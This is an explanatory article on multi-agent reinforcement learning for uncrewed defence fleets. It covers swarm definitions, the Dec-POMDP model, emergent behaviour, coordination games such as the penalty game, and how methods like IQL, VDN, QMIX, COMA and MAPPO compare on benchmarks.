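# Multi-agent reinforcement learning in defence fleets: how collective behaviour is learned, how it fails and how it can be assured

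## Fleets, learning agents and emergent behaviour

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-makers learn together, by trial and error, in a shared environment. A numerical score rewards good outcomes, and training adjusts the software so that actions that led to high scores become more frequent. Armed forces are interested partly because uncrewed vehicles need many people to run them. Even a small drone can take up to six people to control and maintain unless it follows a pre-programmed path, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. If a group of vehicles could coordinate itself, one person might be able to run several. With MARL, engineers write the score and build the practice environment but don't specify the coordination, so they have to find out after training what the group has learned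 to do.

A *fleet* is a group of uncrewed vehicles with a common task, whether or not the vehicles are alike. A *swarm* is a fleet whose members coordinate mainly through local information, without a central controller. Kaminka (2025), in *Swarms can be rational*, explains that large groups tend towards this form because the number of neighbours each member can sense or signal to does not grow with the group, so past some size each member deals with only a few of the others.

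Usage is much looser than that. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, found no agreed definition, and the experts they cite disagreed on whether a swarm starts at two robots or at forty. GAO's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, sets the minimum at three drones and allows a ground station to control them all. Built In's *What Is a Drone Swarm?* includes a "sole command center" in its definition, which is nearly the opposite of the decentralised sense.

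### Four ways to coordinate a fleet

Suppose five small aircraft have to search a patch of sea for a missing boat. If they are remotely controlled, five pilots steer them by radio, and any coordination happens between the pilots.

Under scripted coordination, someone divides the sea into five strips before take-off and loads a fixed path into each aircraft, which flies it whatever happens. Light shows are the best-known case. Intel flew 1,218 drones for the 2018 Winter Olympics, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that an external computer commanded each one and that the drones had no decision-making autonomy.

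Planning by optimisation starts from a model of the problem (a map, speeds, fuel) and a stated objective, such as the shortest total search time. An algorithm then computes routes and can recompute them if an aircraft drops out. The computation can run in one place, or the aircraft can share it, for instance through an auction in which each aircraft bids for the areas it can reach with the least time or fuel.

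Engineers supply a simulator and a score, and the simulated aircraft learn a policy by practising. The policy is usually a neural network, a large set of tuned numbers that turns sensor readings into actions. An inspector can read a script or check a planner's model and objective, but can tell very little about where the aircraft will go from reading a network's numbers.

Real systems mix learned and programmed behaviour. In the robot experiments that Kaminka describes, the robots used learning only to choose how to respond to an impending collision, while ordinary programs controlled the searching and carrying.

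Press reports seldom specify which of the four they mean. GAO itself uses the term "drone swarms" for predefined flight paths, central control, distributed control and AI-taught behaviour. In March 2026, Chinese state television showed a more recent example, Atlas, in which one command vehicle reportedly manages up to 96 drones. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* repeats the claim that an algorithm lets each drone make its own decisions, and adds that nobody has independently verified any of it. Even if the claim is true, the drones could be following hand-written rules rather than learned behaviour, and the number of vehicles doesn't show which.

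### Agents, observations, rewards and policies

In reinforcement learning, an *agent* is a decision-maker, here the software of one aircraft. In this example, the sea is divided into a grid of 100 squares. At each step an agent receives an *observation*, which consists of its position, the camera image of the square below and perhaps a radio message from a neighbour. It then chooses an *action*, here a move north, south, east or west. The *reward* is a number that scores what happened. The team loses 1 point for every step and gains 100 when any aircraft finds the boat.

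A *policy* is the rule by which an agent turns observations into actions, and the *joint policy* is the set of all five agents' policies. Good policies usually need memory. An aircraft over empty water gets the same camera image on its first visit as on its tenth, so a policy that reacts only to the latest image may circle forever. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) warns that memoryless policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history.

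Aircraft often cannot measure the team's reward themselves. Kaminka gives the example of foraging robots whose success is the total number of items in the nest. A robot in the field cannot count those items, so it cannot tell whether its last action helped the group. Trainers can compute the team's score in a simulator, but a fleet that kept learning after deployment would need a substitute that each aircraft could measure locally.

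### The formal model of a team

The standard model for such a team is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the present actions. In Amato's notation the model has these parts:

- $\mathbb{I}$ is the set of agents, here the five aircraft.
- $\mathbb{S}$ is the set of states. A state is the full truth at one moment, including where the boat is. A distribution $b_0$ gives the probabilities of the starting states.
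- $\mathbb{A}_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. One action from each agent makes a joint action $\mathbf{a}$, and four moves for each of five aircraft give $4^5 = 1{,}024$ joint actions.
- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s') = \Pr(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ is the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$. Wind may push an aircraft one square too far.
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the reward, one number for the whole team.
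- $\mathbb{O}_i$ is the set of observations that agent $i$ can receive, and $O$ gives their probabilities. In haze the camera may miss a boat directly below.
- $\mathcal{H}$ is the horizon, the number of steps before the task ends, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a find worth 100 points counts for about 37 if it comes 100 steps from now.

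Each agent's policy $\pi_i$ maps that agent's own history of actions and observations to its next action. The problem is to find the joint policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total,

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\mathcal{H}-1} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right].$$

Most of the difficulty arises because each aircraft must act on its own history. If every aircraft could observe the full state, designers could solve the problem for a single controller with 1,024 actions and give each aircraft its part of the solution. This method fails when histories are private, because each aircraft has to act well without access to the others' observations.

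Amato shows the size of the problem by counting policies. In a simplified version of the example, the camera reports only "boat" or "no boat" and the search lasts three steps. An aircraft can then face $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$ different histories, which gives $4^7 = 16{,}384$ possible policies for one aircraft and about $10^{21}$ joint policies for five. With ten steps, the number of joint policies has 3,080 digits. The problem is NEXP-complete, so exact methods take roughly doubly exponential time in the worst case. Learning algorithms use sampling to avoid enumerating every policy, but they normally don't prove that the trained joint policy is the best one, or rule out that a quite different one would have scored about the same.

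*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that each agent in a team influences the learning process that the others experience. This further complicates learning, because while one aircraft is working out how to behave around its neighbours, the neighbours are changing too.

A *Markov game* replaces the single team reward with a separate reward function $R_i$ for each agent. When agents have private observations, the model is called a partially observable stochastic game, and the Dec-POMDP is the special case in which all the $R_i$ are equal. With separate rewards, "the best joint policy" has no obvious meaning, because a change that raises one agent's total may lower another's. Such conflicts can arise even in a fleet whose owner has only one goal. If each aircraft is rewarded only for the squares it covers itself, two of them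 may race for the same promising corner while the rest of the sea goes unsearched. Kaminka discusses this loss in team performance, which game theory calls the price of anarchy, and argues that for some tasks a designer can avoid it by building individual rewards that also count an action's approximate effect on others.

### A flock from three rules

*Emergent behaviour* is a pattern of the whole group that is written into no single agent and arises from their interactions. The classic demonstration comes from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock of birds without scripting each path by hand, a job he thought tedious, prone to error and hard to edit afterwards. He gave every simulated bird, or "boid", the same three rules, in falling order of precedence:

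1. Avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
2. Try to match the velocity (heading and speed) of nearby flockmates.
3. Try to stay close to nearby flockmates.

Each rule refers only to a boid's neighbouring "flockmates", and none specifies a shape, route or leader. When many boids run together, they move as a flock, which viewers recognised at once. Reynolds enjoyed not knowing how a run would turn out, until deadlines came near and he had to coax the flock into going where the film needed it: "these darn boids seem to have a mind of their own!"

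Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method that connects individual rules with the group behaviour they produce, even for swarms with hand-written rules. In a trained fleet, the individual rules are also learned, which adds a second unknown.

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, turn the idea into a formula. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a specification, a test that a behaviour either passes or fails. A system of $N$ agents has an emergent property when

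$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) \neq \bigwedge_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{F}(\pi_i),$$

that is, when the verdict on the group differs from the verdict one would reach by testing the members separately and requiring all of them to pass. The inequality runs both ways. No boid passes the test "forms a flock" alone, yet the group does. The worrying direction is the other one, where every member passes and the group fails.

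Their experiments show the second direction at a very small scale. In one grid world, two agents start on either side of a narrow gap, and each has a target beyond it. An agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 50 for reaching a target. It observes its own position and that of the nearest target, but not the other agent. When the researchers trained the agents separately and then put them together, performance dropped in ways that could amount to a safety failure in a real installation. Agents that planned their routes instead of learning them had similar problems, so learning was not the cause. Altmann and colleagues blame the step in which a designer splits a group goal into individual goals, which loses something about how the agents interact. Two agents on a grid are much simpler than a fleet, and agents trained together would have encountered each other at the gap during training.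 The result applies most directly to fleets assembled from separately developed parts, a comparison the researchers make themselves.

### Types of emergence, and why feedback matters

Altmann and colleagues sort emergence into four types, taken from Fromm's *Types and Forms of Emergence*. The types differ mainly in feedback, meaning the influence of the group's pattern on its members.

| Type | Feedback from group to members | Examples | Predictability |
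|---|---|---|---|
| I, simple or nominal | None | The function of a program; the pressure of a gas | Predictable |
| II, weak | One simple kind, damping or amplifying | Flocks, foraging ants; market bubbles | In principle, though not in every detail |
| III, multiple | Several kinds at once, often with adaptation | Cooperation in repeated social games; ecosystems | Chaotic or not predictable |
| IV, strong | Many levels, with vast numbers of possible states | The origin of life; the origin of culture | Not even in principle |

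The picture in a drone light show is type I, because no single drone contains it, but a designer planned it and it does not alter the drones' paths. Reynolds' flock is type II. Altmann and colleagues place multi-agent systems mostly in types II and III. A team in training fits type III well, because the agents react to one another and also change their policies in response. If the engineers freeze the policies before deployment, they remove the second feedback loop, and the fleet arguably moves some way back towards type II. Type IV does not seem to apply to software, since every move of a simulated fleet follows from its programs and their inputs.

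The positions of the five aircraft determine what each observes, the observations determine their moves, and the moves produce new positions. Because of this feedback, each aircraft and the group affect each other, so nobody can work out the group's behaviour by calculating one aircraft's path and then adding the others, as one could without feedback.

Feedback between aircraft can either shrink a small disturbance or amplify it. Suppose a gust shifts one aircraft by a metre, and each round of mutual adjustment multiplies the shift by 0.9. After 50 rounds, about 5 millimetres remain. If each round multiplies it by 1.1 instead, the shift grows to 117 metres. Aircraft that steer away from crowded areas shrink disturbances, while those that steer towards wherever others have gathered amplify them, and the part of the sea where they all end up is a matter of chance. A trained policy may shrink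 disturbances in some situations and amplify them in others, and the person who wrote the reward did not choose where the boundary lies.

### Two senses of "unpredictable"

People who call a swarm unpredictable may mean either of two things, both of which have a history in the philosophy of emergence. In the first sense, the behaviour is *unknown to the designer*. Fromm reports that the philosopher David Chalmers defines weak emergence roughly in this way, as behaviour that is unexpected given the principles of the lower level. Unpredictability in this sense depends on what the designer knows, so it can lessen with experience. After watching his boids for long enough, Reynolds could presumably predict what a flock would do at an obstacle.

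In the second sense, the behaviour is *not computable without running the system*. This is close to Mark Bedau's definition, also in Fromm, that one can derive the pattern from the parts, but only by simulation. (Computer scientists use "uncomputable" in a stronger sense, for a problem that no program can solve.) Experience helps less here, because an expert may know how a typical run goes and still have no formula that gives the outcome of a particular run.

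Either sense can hold without the other. If a drone light show has a typing error in one flight path, the resulting collision may surprise the designer, although anyone who had read the script could have predicted it with pencil and paper. The general habits of a familiar flock may surprise nobody, yet predicting where one bird will be in a minute may still take a full simulation.

Both kinds of ignorance usually apply to a trained fleet at first. Simulation reduces the first kind, but each run tests only the conditions it simulates. Five aircraft and one boat on 100 squares have $100^6$ starting arrangements, and a computer doing one run per second would need more than 31,000 years to try them all. Treating the aircraft as interchangeable reduces that to just under 300 years, but this still leaves out wind, haze and broken radios. Engineers therefore test a sample and infer the rest.

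## How a team learns from a shared reward

Each of the five search aircraft starts out moving more or less at random, and its policy improves over thousands of simulated searches. Some learning methods have firm guarantees when only one aircraft is learning. *Q-learning* keeps an estimate, written Q, of the total reward that each action leads to. Claus and Boutilier (1998) note in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* that a lone learner's Q estimates converge on the true values if it keeps trying every action and gradually makes smaller corrections to its estimates. This guarantee no longer holds when several learners share an environment.

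Learning as a team is difficult partly because each agent's partners change their behaviour. Suppose aircraft 1 finds that the north-east corner is a good place to search, because aircraft 2 usually stays in the south. Aircraft 2 is learning too, and starts to visit the north-east. What aircraft 1 learned is no longer true, although nothing about the sea or the boat has changed. Researchers call such an environment *non-stationary*, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists instability, oscillation and failure to converge among the consequences. Self-play, in which agents train against copies of themselves, adds opponents that change as well.

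The shared reward also doesn't show which agent earned it. If aircraft 3 finds the boat after 40 steps, the team scores 60 points before discounting, and all five aircraft receive the full 60, including one that circled the same empty square the whole time. Working out how much each agent's actions contributed is the problem of *credit assignment*. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call reward "spurious" when it came from a teammate's unobserved behaviour. In the circling aircraft's data, circling looks like a cause of success. Such errors tend to average out over many runs, but a larger team produces more of them because less of the score depends on any one member.

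Finally, a team of $n$ agents, each with $|A|$ actions, has $|A|^n$ joint actions. The search team's 1,024 joint actions would become about a million with ten aircraft and about a trillion with twenty. An algorithm that needed a separate estimate for every joint action would never try most of them.

### The penalty game

Claus and Boutilier devised a game for two players that isolates the first of these difficulties. One can picture two aircraft that meet head-on in a narrow gap. If both keep left, or both keep right, they pass. If one keeps left and the other right, they collide. Turning back is safe whatever the other does, but earns little. Both aircraft receive the same payoff:

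| | Partner keeps left | Partner turns back | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 10 | 0 | −100 |
| **Turn back** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Keep right** | −100 | 0 | 10 |

Anyone who can see the table would agree on a side and collect 10. The learners cannot see it. Early in training the partner chooses at random, so the average payoffs are

$$\text{left: } \frac{10+0-100}{3} = -30, \qquad \text{back: } \frac{0+2+0}{3} \approx 0.67, \qquad \text{right: } \frac{-100+0+10}{3} = -30.$$

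Each aircraft therefore learns to turn back, and once both do so, neither gains by changing alone. An aircraft that keeps left while its partner turns back, for example, gets 0 instead of 2. Game theorists call such a combination of actions a *Nash equilibrium*. The pair can leave it only if both try the same side at the same moment.

Continued exploration makes the escape even less attractive. Suppose each aircraft turns back 90 per cent of the time and tries each side 5 per cent of the time. Keeping left is then worth $0.05 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 100 = -4.5$ on average, against 1.8 for turning back. The learners have the payoffs right for their current partner, but that partner is still exploring. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains this effect, usually called *relative overgeneralisation*, in which a good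 action looks bad because partners have not yet learned to match it.

If the penalty is $k$ instead of −100, keeping left has an expected payoff of $(10+k)/3$ with a random partner, which exceeds 0.67 only if $k$ is above −8. Claus and Boutilier varied $k$ from 0 to −100, with 100 trials for each setting, and found that larger penalties made the pair less likely to reach a payoff of 10. An engineer who raises the collision penalty to make a fleet safer may get one that never attempts the manoeuvre. Constrained training sets a separate limit on collisions instead of penalising them in the reward.

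Claus and Boutilier also tried learners that could see each other's actions and kept a value for all nine pairs. These learners did little better, even though their values identified the two pairs worth 10. To choose an action, each still weighted the payoffs by its partner's past behaviour, which produced roughly the same averages as above. In preliminary tests with a milder penalty of −10, the pair reached 10 every time when each learner gave extra weight to the best payoff an action could bring, while still taking account of what its partner was likely to do. This optimism worked poorly on its own, because the two good outcomes look equally attractive and the aircraft may pick different ones.

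### Independent learning

In independent learning, each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats its partners as part of the environment. Independent Q-learning (IQL) uses the update

$$Q_i(h_i,a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(h_i,a_i) + \lambda\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(h_i',a') - Q_i(h_i,a_i)\right].$$

Here $h_i$ is agent $i$'s own history of observations and actions, $h_i'$ is that history one step later, $r$ is the team's reward and $\lambda$ is the size of the correction. The bracket compares the old estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, and the formula has no term for the other agents.

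The alternative is to adjust the policy itself. An independent *policy-gradient* method changes the numbers $\theta_i$ in agent $i$'s network in small steps that raise its expected total reward $J_i$:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{A}_i\,\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\right],$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and the *advantage* $\hat{A}_i$ estimates how much better an action turned out than the agent's usual behaviour. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely. IPPO, the best-known version, applies an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to each agent separately.

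Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that IQL has no general guarantee of convergence, even with unlimited exploration. Claus and Boutilier prove convergence for repeated one-step games, provided that exploration dies away, but only to some equilibrium, which could be the one where the agents turn back.

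Rashid and colleagues review methods that try to fix independent learning by ignoring or shrinking any update that would lower an agent's estimate of an action's value. The reasoning is that a bad result may have come from the partner's experimenting. The earliest of these methods provably finds the best joint action in a deterministic environment if there is only one such action. The penalty game has two, so the proof does not cover it. Agents using these methods would value left and right equally at 10, and could still collide.

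In practice, independent learning does better than this suggests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls independent learners surprisingly strong baselines, especially when the agents have symmetric roles and share one network. Some of IQL's weakness comes from reusing stored experiences. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) argue that these experiences are misleading because the other agents' behaviour has since changed. IPPO learns only from recent behaviour, so it avoids most of this problem.

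Robots that learn on board may have to split the task among small learners because they have so little memory. Shtossel and Kaminka (2026), in *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms*, list common research robots with between 2 and 192 kilobytes of memory and no way to share information across the swarm. A robot that marks each of the 24 cells around it as free or occupied can face $2^{24}$, or nearly 17 million, situations, which is too many to store. Shtossel and Kaminka give each direction its own learner and combine the learners' recommendations into one movement. Together, the learners store only 48 states for the same 24 cells. In simulated foraging with eight sensors per robot, this worked about as well as learning over the full state.

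The robots assign credit using a local estimate of the *difference reward*, each robot's marginal contribution to the swarm. Each robot makes this estimate without any radio messages, by timing how long it spends avoiding collisions and how long it then works undisturbed. This is an example of the locally measurable substitute that a fleet needs to keep learning in the field.

### Centralised training with decentralised execution

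The opposite extreme treats the whole fleet as a single agent that takes in every member's observations and outputs a joint action. Having only one learner removes the non-stationarity caused by several agents learning at once. But the number of possible joint actions grows exponentially with fleet size, and the fleet needs working radio links to a central controller at every step.

A centralised learner can also learn badly with only two agents. Sunehag and colleagues found that it often ended up with one active agent and one "lazy" one. They compare this to a football team in which one player has become the better scorer. When the weaker player shoots, the team does worse on average, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never improves.

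Most current methods take a middle course, *centralised training with decentralised execution*. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* calls this the dominant approach to cooperative teams. In the simulator, the training algorithm uses the positions of every aircraft and the boat, while the policies receive only the information each aircraft will have in flight. After training, the engineers discard the part of the system that needed the extra information. This information improves training, but if the right move depends on something no aircraft can observe or infer, the trained fleet will still get it wrong.

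### Splitting the team's value: VDN and QMIX

Value decomposition learns one estimate for the whole team but builds it out of individual parts. In value-decomposition networks (VDN), which Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017, the parts simply add up:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i,a_i).$$

The algorithm compares $Q_{tot}$ with the team's reward and passes the error back through the sum into every agent's network. Nobody specifies individual rewards. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) describes the result as learned credit assignment, where each agent's credit depends on how well its own situation and action predict the team's return. An aircraft that circles in every run, whether the search succeeds or fails, gets little credit because its circling does not help predict the return.

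The sum is also easier to maximise, because each agent only has to maximise its own part. Five aircraft with four actions each can do this by comparing 20 numbers instead of 1,024, without exchanging messages.

A sum cannot express every kind of teamwork, however. Rashid and colleagues show this with a two-step game in which the first agent chooses which of two tables the pair will play. The first table always gives a reward of 7. The second gives 8 if both agents choose their second action, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Because no sum reproduces 0, 1, 1 and 8, VDN estimated the second table's best outcome at 6.51, so it chose the first table and earned 7 instead of the available 8.

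Their own method, QMIX, replaces the sum with a more flexible function:

$$Q_{tot} = f_s(Q_1,\dots,Q_n), \qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \text{ for every agent } i.$$

The condition means that the team's value never falls when an individual value rises. This ensures that each agent's own best choice is also part of the team's estimated best choice. The function $f_s$ is a small neural network, the *mixing network*, whose weights cannot be negative. Another network sets those weights from the full state $s$, so an aircraft's contribution can count for more in some situations than in others. In the two-step game, QMIX learned the correct values and earned 8.

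The penalty game defeats both. In a sum, moving from right to left must change the total by the same amount whatever the partner does. The four corner payoffs would then have to satisfy

$$Q(\text{left},\text{left}) + Q(\text{right},\text{right}) = Q(\text{left},\text{right}) + Q(\text{right},\text{left}),$$

but the left side is 20 and the right side is −200. If training samples all nine pairs equally often, the closest sum that VDN can find is this:

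| | Partner keeps left | Partner turns back | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | −40.2 | −9.6 | −40.2 |
| **Turn back** | −9.6 | 21.1 | −9.6 |
| **Keep right** | −40.2 | −9.6 | −40.2 |

Both aircraft turn back, with an estimated value of 21.1 for an outcome that pays 2.

Under QMIX, switching the first aircraft's action can change the team's value by different amounts in different columns, but it cannot raise the value in one column and lower it in another. Suppose the first aircraft's individual value for left is at least as high as its value for right. QMIX then requires left to be at least as good for the team in every column, which would make −100 at least as good as 10 in the last column. The opposite assumption leads to the same kind of contradiction in the first column. Rashid and colleagues explain that, more generally, QMIX cannot exactly represent a task in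 which one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment. This dependence is common when aircraft in a fleet manoeuvre close together.

Wrong value estimates do not always lead to a wrong choice. In a game that pays 2, 1, 1 and 8, QMIX cannot fit the values but still picks the 8. Later methods try to loosen the restriction. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) gives more weight to errors on promising joint actions during training. QTRAN can represent many more payoff tables, but it relies on an approximation that is hard to train, and in tests by Rashid and colleagues it barely beat IQL on fairly easy tasks.

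### Actors and critics: MADDPG, COMA and MAPPO

An *actor-critic* method trains two kinds of network. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the future reward the team can expect, and the algorithm uses that estimate to correct the actor. Only the actor is deployed, so engineers can give the critic the full state and every agent's actions during training.

Lowe and colleagues introduced MADDPG in 2017 for continuous actions, such as a steering angle. Each agent's policy $\mu_i$ outputs one exact action, and each agent has its own critic $Q_i$, which takes in all agents' information. The update is

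$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(h_i)\;\nabla_{a_i} Q_i(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\Big|_{a_i=\mu_i(h_i)}\right].$$

The second factor estimates whether steering slightly further left would raise the total reward, given what the other agents did. The first factor converts that estimate into changes to the policy's parameters. Because each agent has its own critic, the method also works when agents have different or opposing rewards. However, each critic's input grows with the size of the team.

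COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, addresses credit assignment directly. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, started from the difference reward, which compares the team's reward with what the team would have earned had one agent taken some default action. That normally requires an extra simulation for each agent, and somebody has to choose the default. COMA uses its critic instead and averages over everything the agent might have done:

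$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\,Q\big(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},a_i')\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ denotes the other agents' actions, which stay fixed. COMA's critic takes these actions as inputs, so it needs only four outputs, one for each of the agent's own actions. A naive critic would need one output for each joint action, or 1,024 for the search team.

In the penalty game, suppose both aircraft still choose at random and both happen to keep left, for a payoff of 10. With the partner's choice fixed at left, the first aircraft's three actions would have earned 10, 0 and −100, an average of −30. Its advantage is $10-(-30)=40$, so COMA correctly gives it credit for keeping left. The same action would have had an advantage of −70 if the partner had kept right, and about −0.7 if the partner had turned back. Averaged over the partner's three choices, the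 advantage is −10.2 for keeping left and +20.4 for turning back. COMA therefore pushes both aircraft towards turning back, even though it assigns credit correctly in each case.

*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows the same for Claus and Boutilier's *climbing game*, a related puzzle with a best payoff of 11 and penalties of −30. In this game, a centralised critic produces the same expected update as an independent one. The critic can store the whole payoff table, but each actor has to choose without knowing its partner's choice, so the update averages the table over the partner's current behaviour. The limits of VDN and QMIX therefore only partly explain failures in such games, because a method that stores every payoff correctly can still train the wrong behaviour.

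MAPPO is IPPO with a centralised critic. The critic estimates only how good the overall state is, written $V(s)$, and the advantage $\hat{A}$ measures whether events went better or worse than that. Each policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_i \hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_i^{new}(a_i \mid h_i)}{\pi_i^{old}(a_i \mid h_i)}.$$

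The ratio $\rho_i$ is how much more likely the new policy makes an action than the old one did. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops improving once a good action has become 20 per cent more likely, so a single batch of experience cannot change the policy much. This plausibly suits teams, because partners who change in small steps are easier to adapt to.

### How the methods compare

Papoudakis and colleagues ran nine algorithms on 25 cooperative tasks, tuning each algorithm separately for each environment. Four of the tasks show how much the algorithms' ranking changes from one task to another. In the penalty game, perfect play earns 250 over a run of 25 rounds. In the warehouse task, robots are rewarded only for delivering a requested shelf. In foraging, agents collect items, some of which need several agents at once. In pursuit, a team chases a prey that follows a fixed policy the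 researchers trained beforehand.

| Method | Penalty game, $k=-100$ | Warehouse, 4 robots | Foraging, 4 agents and 5 items | Pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 50 | 0.7 | 0.22 | 22.2 |
| IPPO | 50 | 31.8 | 0.67 | 19.4 |
| VDN | 50 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 24.5 |
| QMIX | 50 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 31.2 |
| MADDPG | 50 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 12.5 |
| COMA | 50 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 8.7 |
| MAPPO | 50 | 49.4 | 0.70 | 18.5 |

In the penalty game, all nine algorithms earned 2 per round, including the two missing from the table. They did no better at penalties of −25, −50 and −75. With no penalty, all nine earned 250 or within a rounding error of it, which fits the threshold of −8 worked out above.

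MAPPO led clearly in the warehouse, where each robot sees only the nine squares around it and four robots can block one another in narrow passages. A critic that knows every robot's position is especially useful there. VDN and QMIX learned almost nothing in the warehouse, probably because rewards were too rare to divide among the robots. In pursuit, where rewards are frequent, QMIX came first. In foraging, IA2C, a plain independent actor-critic method, scored 0.93, higher than any other method in the table. The policy-gradient methods other than MADDPG had ten times as much simulated experience as the rest, to compensate for being unable to reuse old data. That is reasonable if simulation takes little time and computing power, but otherwise it makes them look better than they are.

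The papers that introduced these methods had reported better results. COMA significantly outperformed other multi-agent actor-critic methods when Foerster and colleagues tested it on small battles in the video game StarCraft, but in the later benchmark it was among the weakest in most tasks, with very noisy advantage estimates. MADDPG's poor scores are weaker evidence about how it would perform on aircraft, because all these tasks use discrete rather than continuous actions, and Papoudakis and colleagues attribute the scores to the workaround that MADDPG needs for discrete actions.

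The same families of learners remain in use. *Coordination Matters* (2026) evaluates centralised, value-decomposition, independent and actor-critic learners, including IQL, IPPO and MAPPO. Claus and Boutilier's games are also still in use. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) tests on both the penalty and climbing games, and *QSIM* (2026), which proposes a correction for overestimated values in multi-agent Q-learning, describes the climbing game as a significant challenge for coordination. Whether centralised training is worth the trouble for a given task remains an empirical question, and in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) even the tie-breaking rule could determine which approach did better.

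### Reaching larger groups

Most of the benchmark teams had between two and four members, and none had more than ten. The most common way to train larger teams is to *share parameters*, so that all agents use one network that learns from all their experience. The agents can still behave differently because they observe different things and usually receive an identity number as an extra input. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a shared network needs less data, while separate networks specialise better but usually take longer to train, and their number grows with the team.

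Papoudakis and colleagues found that sharing network parameters between agents raised average scores in all tasks except the matrix games. The differences in average scores were not significant, but the gains were large in some tasks where rewards were rare. Sharing suits a fleet of identical aircraft better than a mix of aircraft and boats, because a mixed fleet's different observations and actions have to fit into the same network. It also means that all the vehicles make the same mistakes, since they use the same network.

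Agents can also learn to communicate. In the penalty game, one bit would be enough. If the first aircraft could announce "left" before moving, the second could keep left and both would earn 10. But at the start of training the messages are noise, so the receiver gains nothing by using them and the sender gains nothing by making them informative. DIAL, a method from 2016, addresses this by treating each message as a set of continuous numbers during training, which lets the algorithm trace the receiver's error back through the message into the sender's network and adjust that network towards messages that would have helped.

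Real radio links carry discrete symbols, so the agents' messages must be converted into that form. *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning* (2023) examines ways to do this. Nobody chooses what the messages mean, so they are as hard for an inspector to interpret as the networks themselves. The fleet may also come to depend on the link. Rashid and colleagues describe an extension of QMIX that limits this dependence by having an agent consult its neighbours only when it rates its two best options almost equally. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (Díez and Aznar, 2026) omits communication for simplicity and robustness, and has each simulated robot navigate by its own camera.

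With 200 aircraft and four moves there are about $10^{120}$ joint actions, and even a list of everyone's actions makes an unwieldy input. *Mean-field* methods replace the list with an average:

$$Q_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_n) \approx Q_i(s,a_i,\bar{a}_i), \qquad \bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j \in N_i} a_j,$$

where $N_i$ is the set of agent $i$'s neighbours. If each action is a list with a 1 for the chosen move and 0 elsewhere, $\bar{a}_i$ gives the fraction of neighbours moving in each direction, which is four numbers however many neighbours there are. The average discards who is doing what. Shtossel and Kaminka illustrate the danger with a similar shortcut, counting nearby robots. They draw two mirror-image situations with the same count, in which the same move is safe in one and dangerous in the other.

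*Graph networks* keep more of that detail. Each vehicle is a node, with a link to every vehicle in range. In each round a vehicle combines its own summary $x_i$ with messages from its neighbours,

$$x_i' = \phi\Big(x_i, \sum_{j \in N_i} \psi(x_i,x_j)\Big),$$

where $\phi$ and $\psi$ are small networks that every vehicle shares. The number of parameters does not depend on the size of the fleet, so engineers can at least run the policy with more vehicles than it trained with. After two rounds, information has travelled two links.

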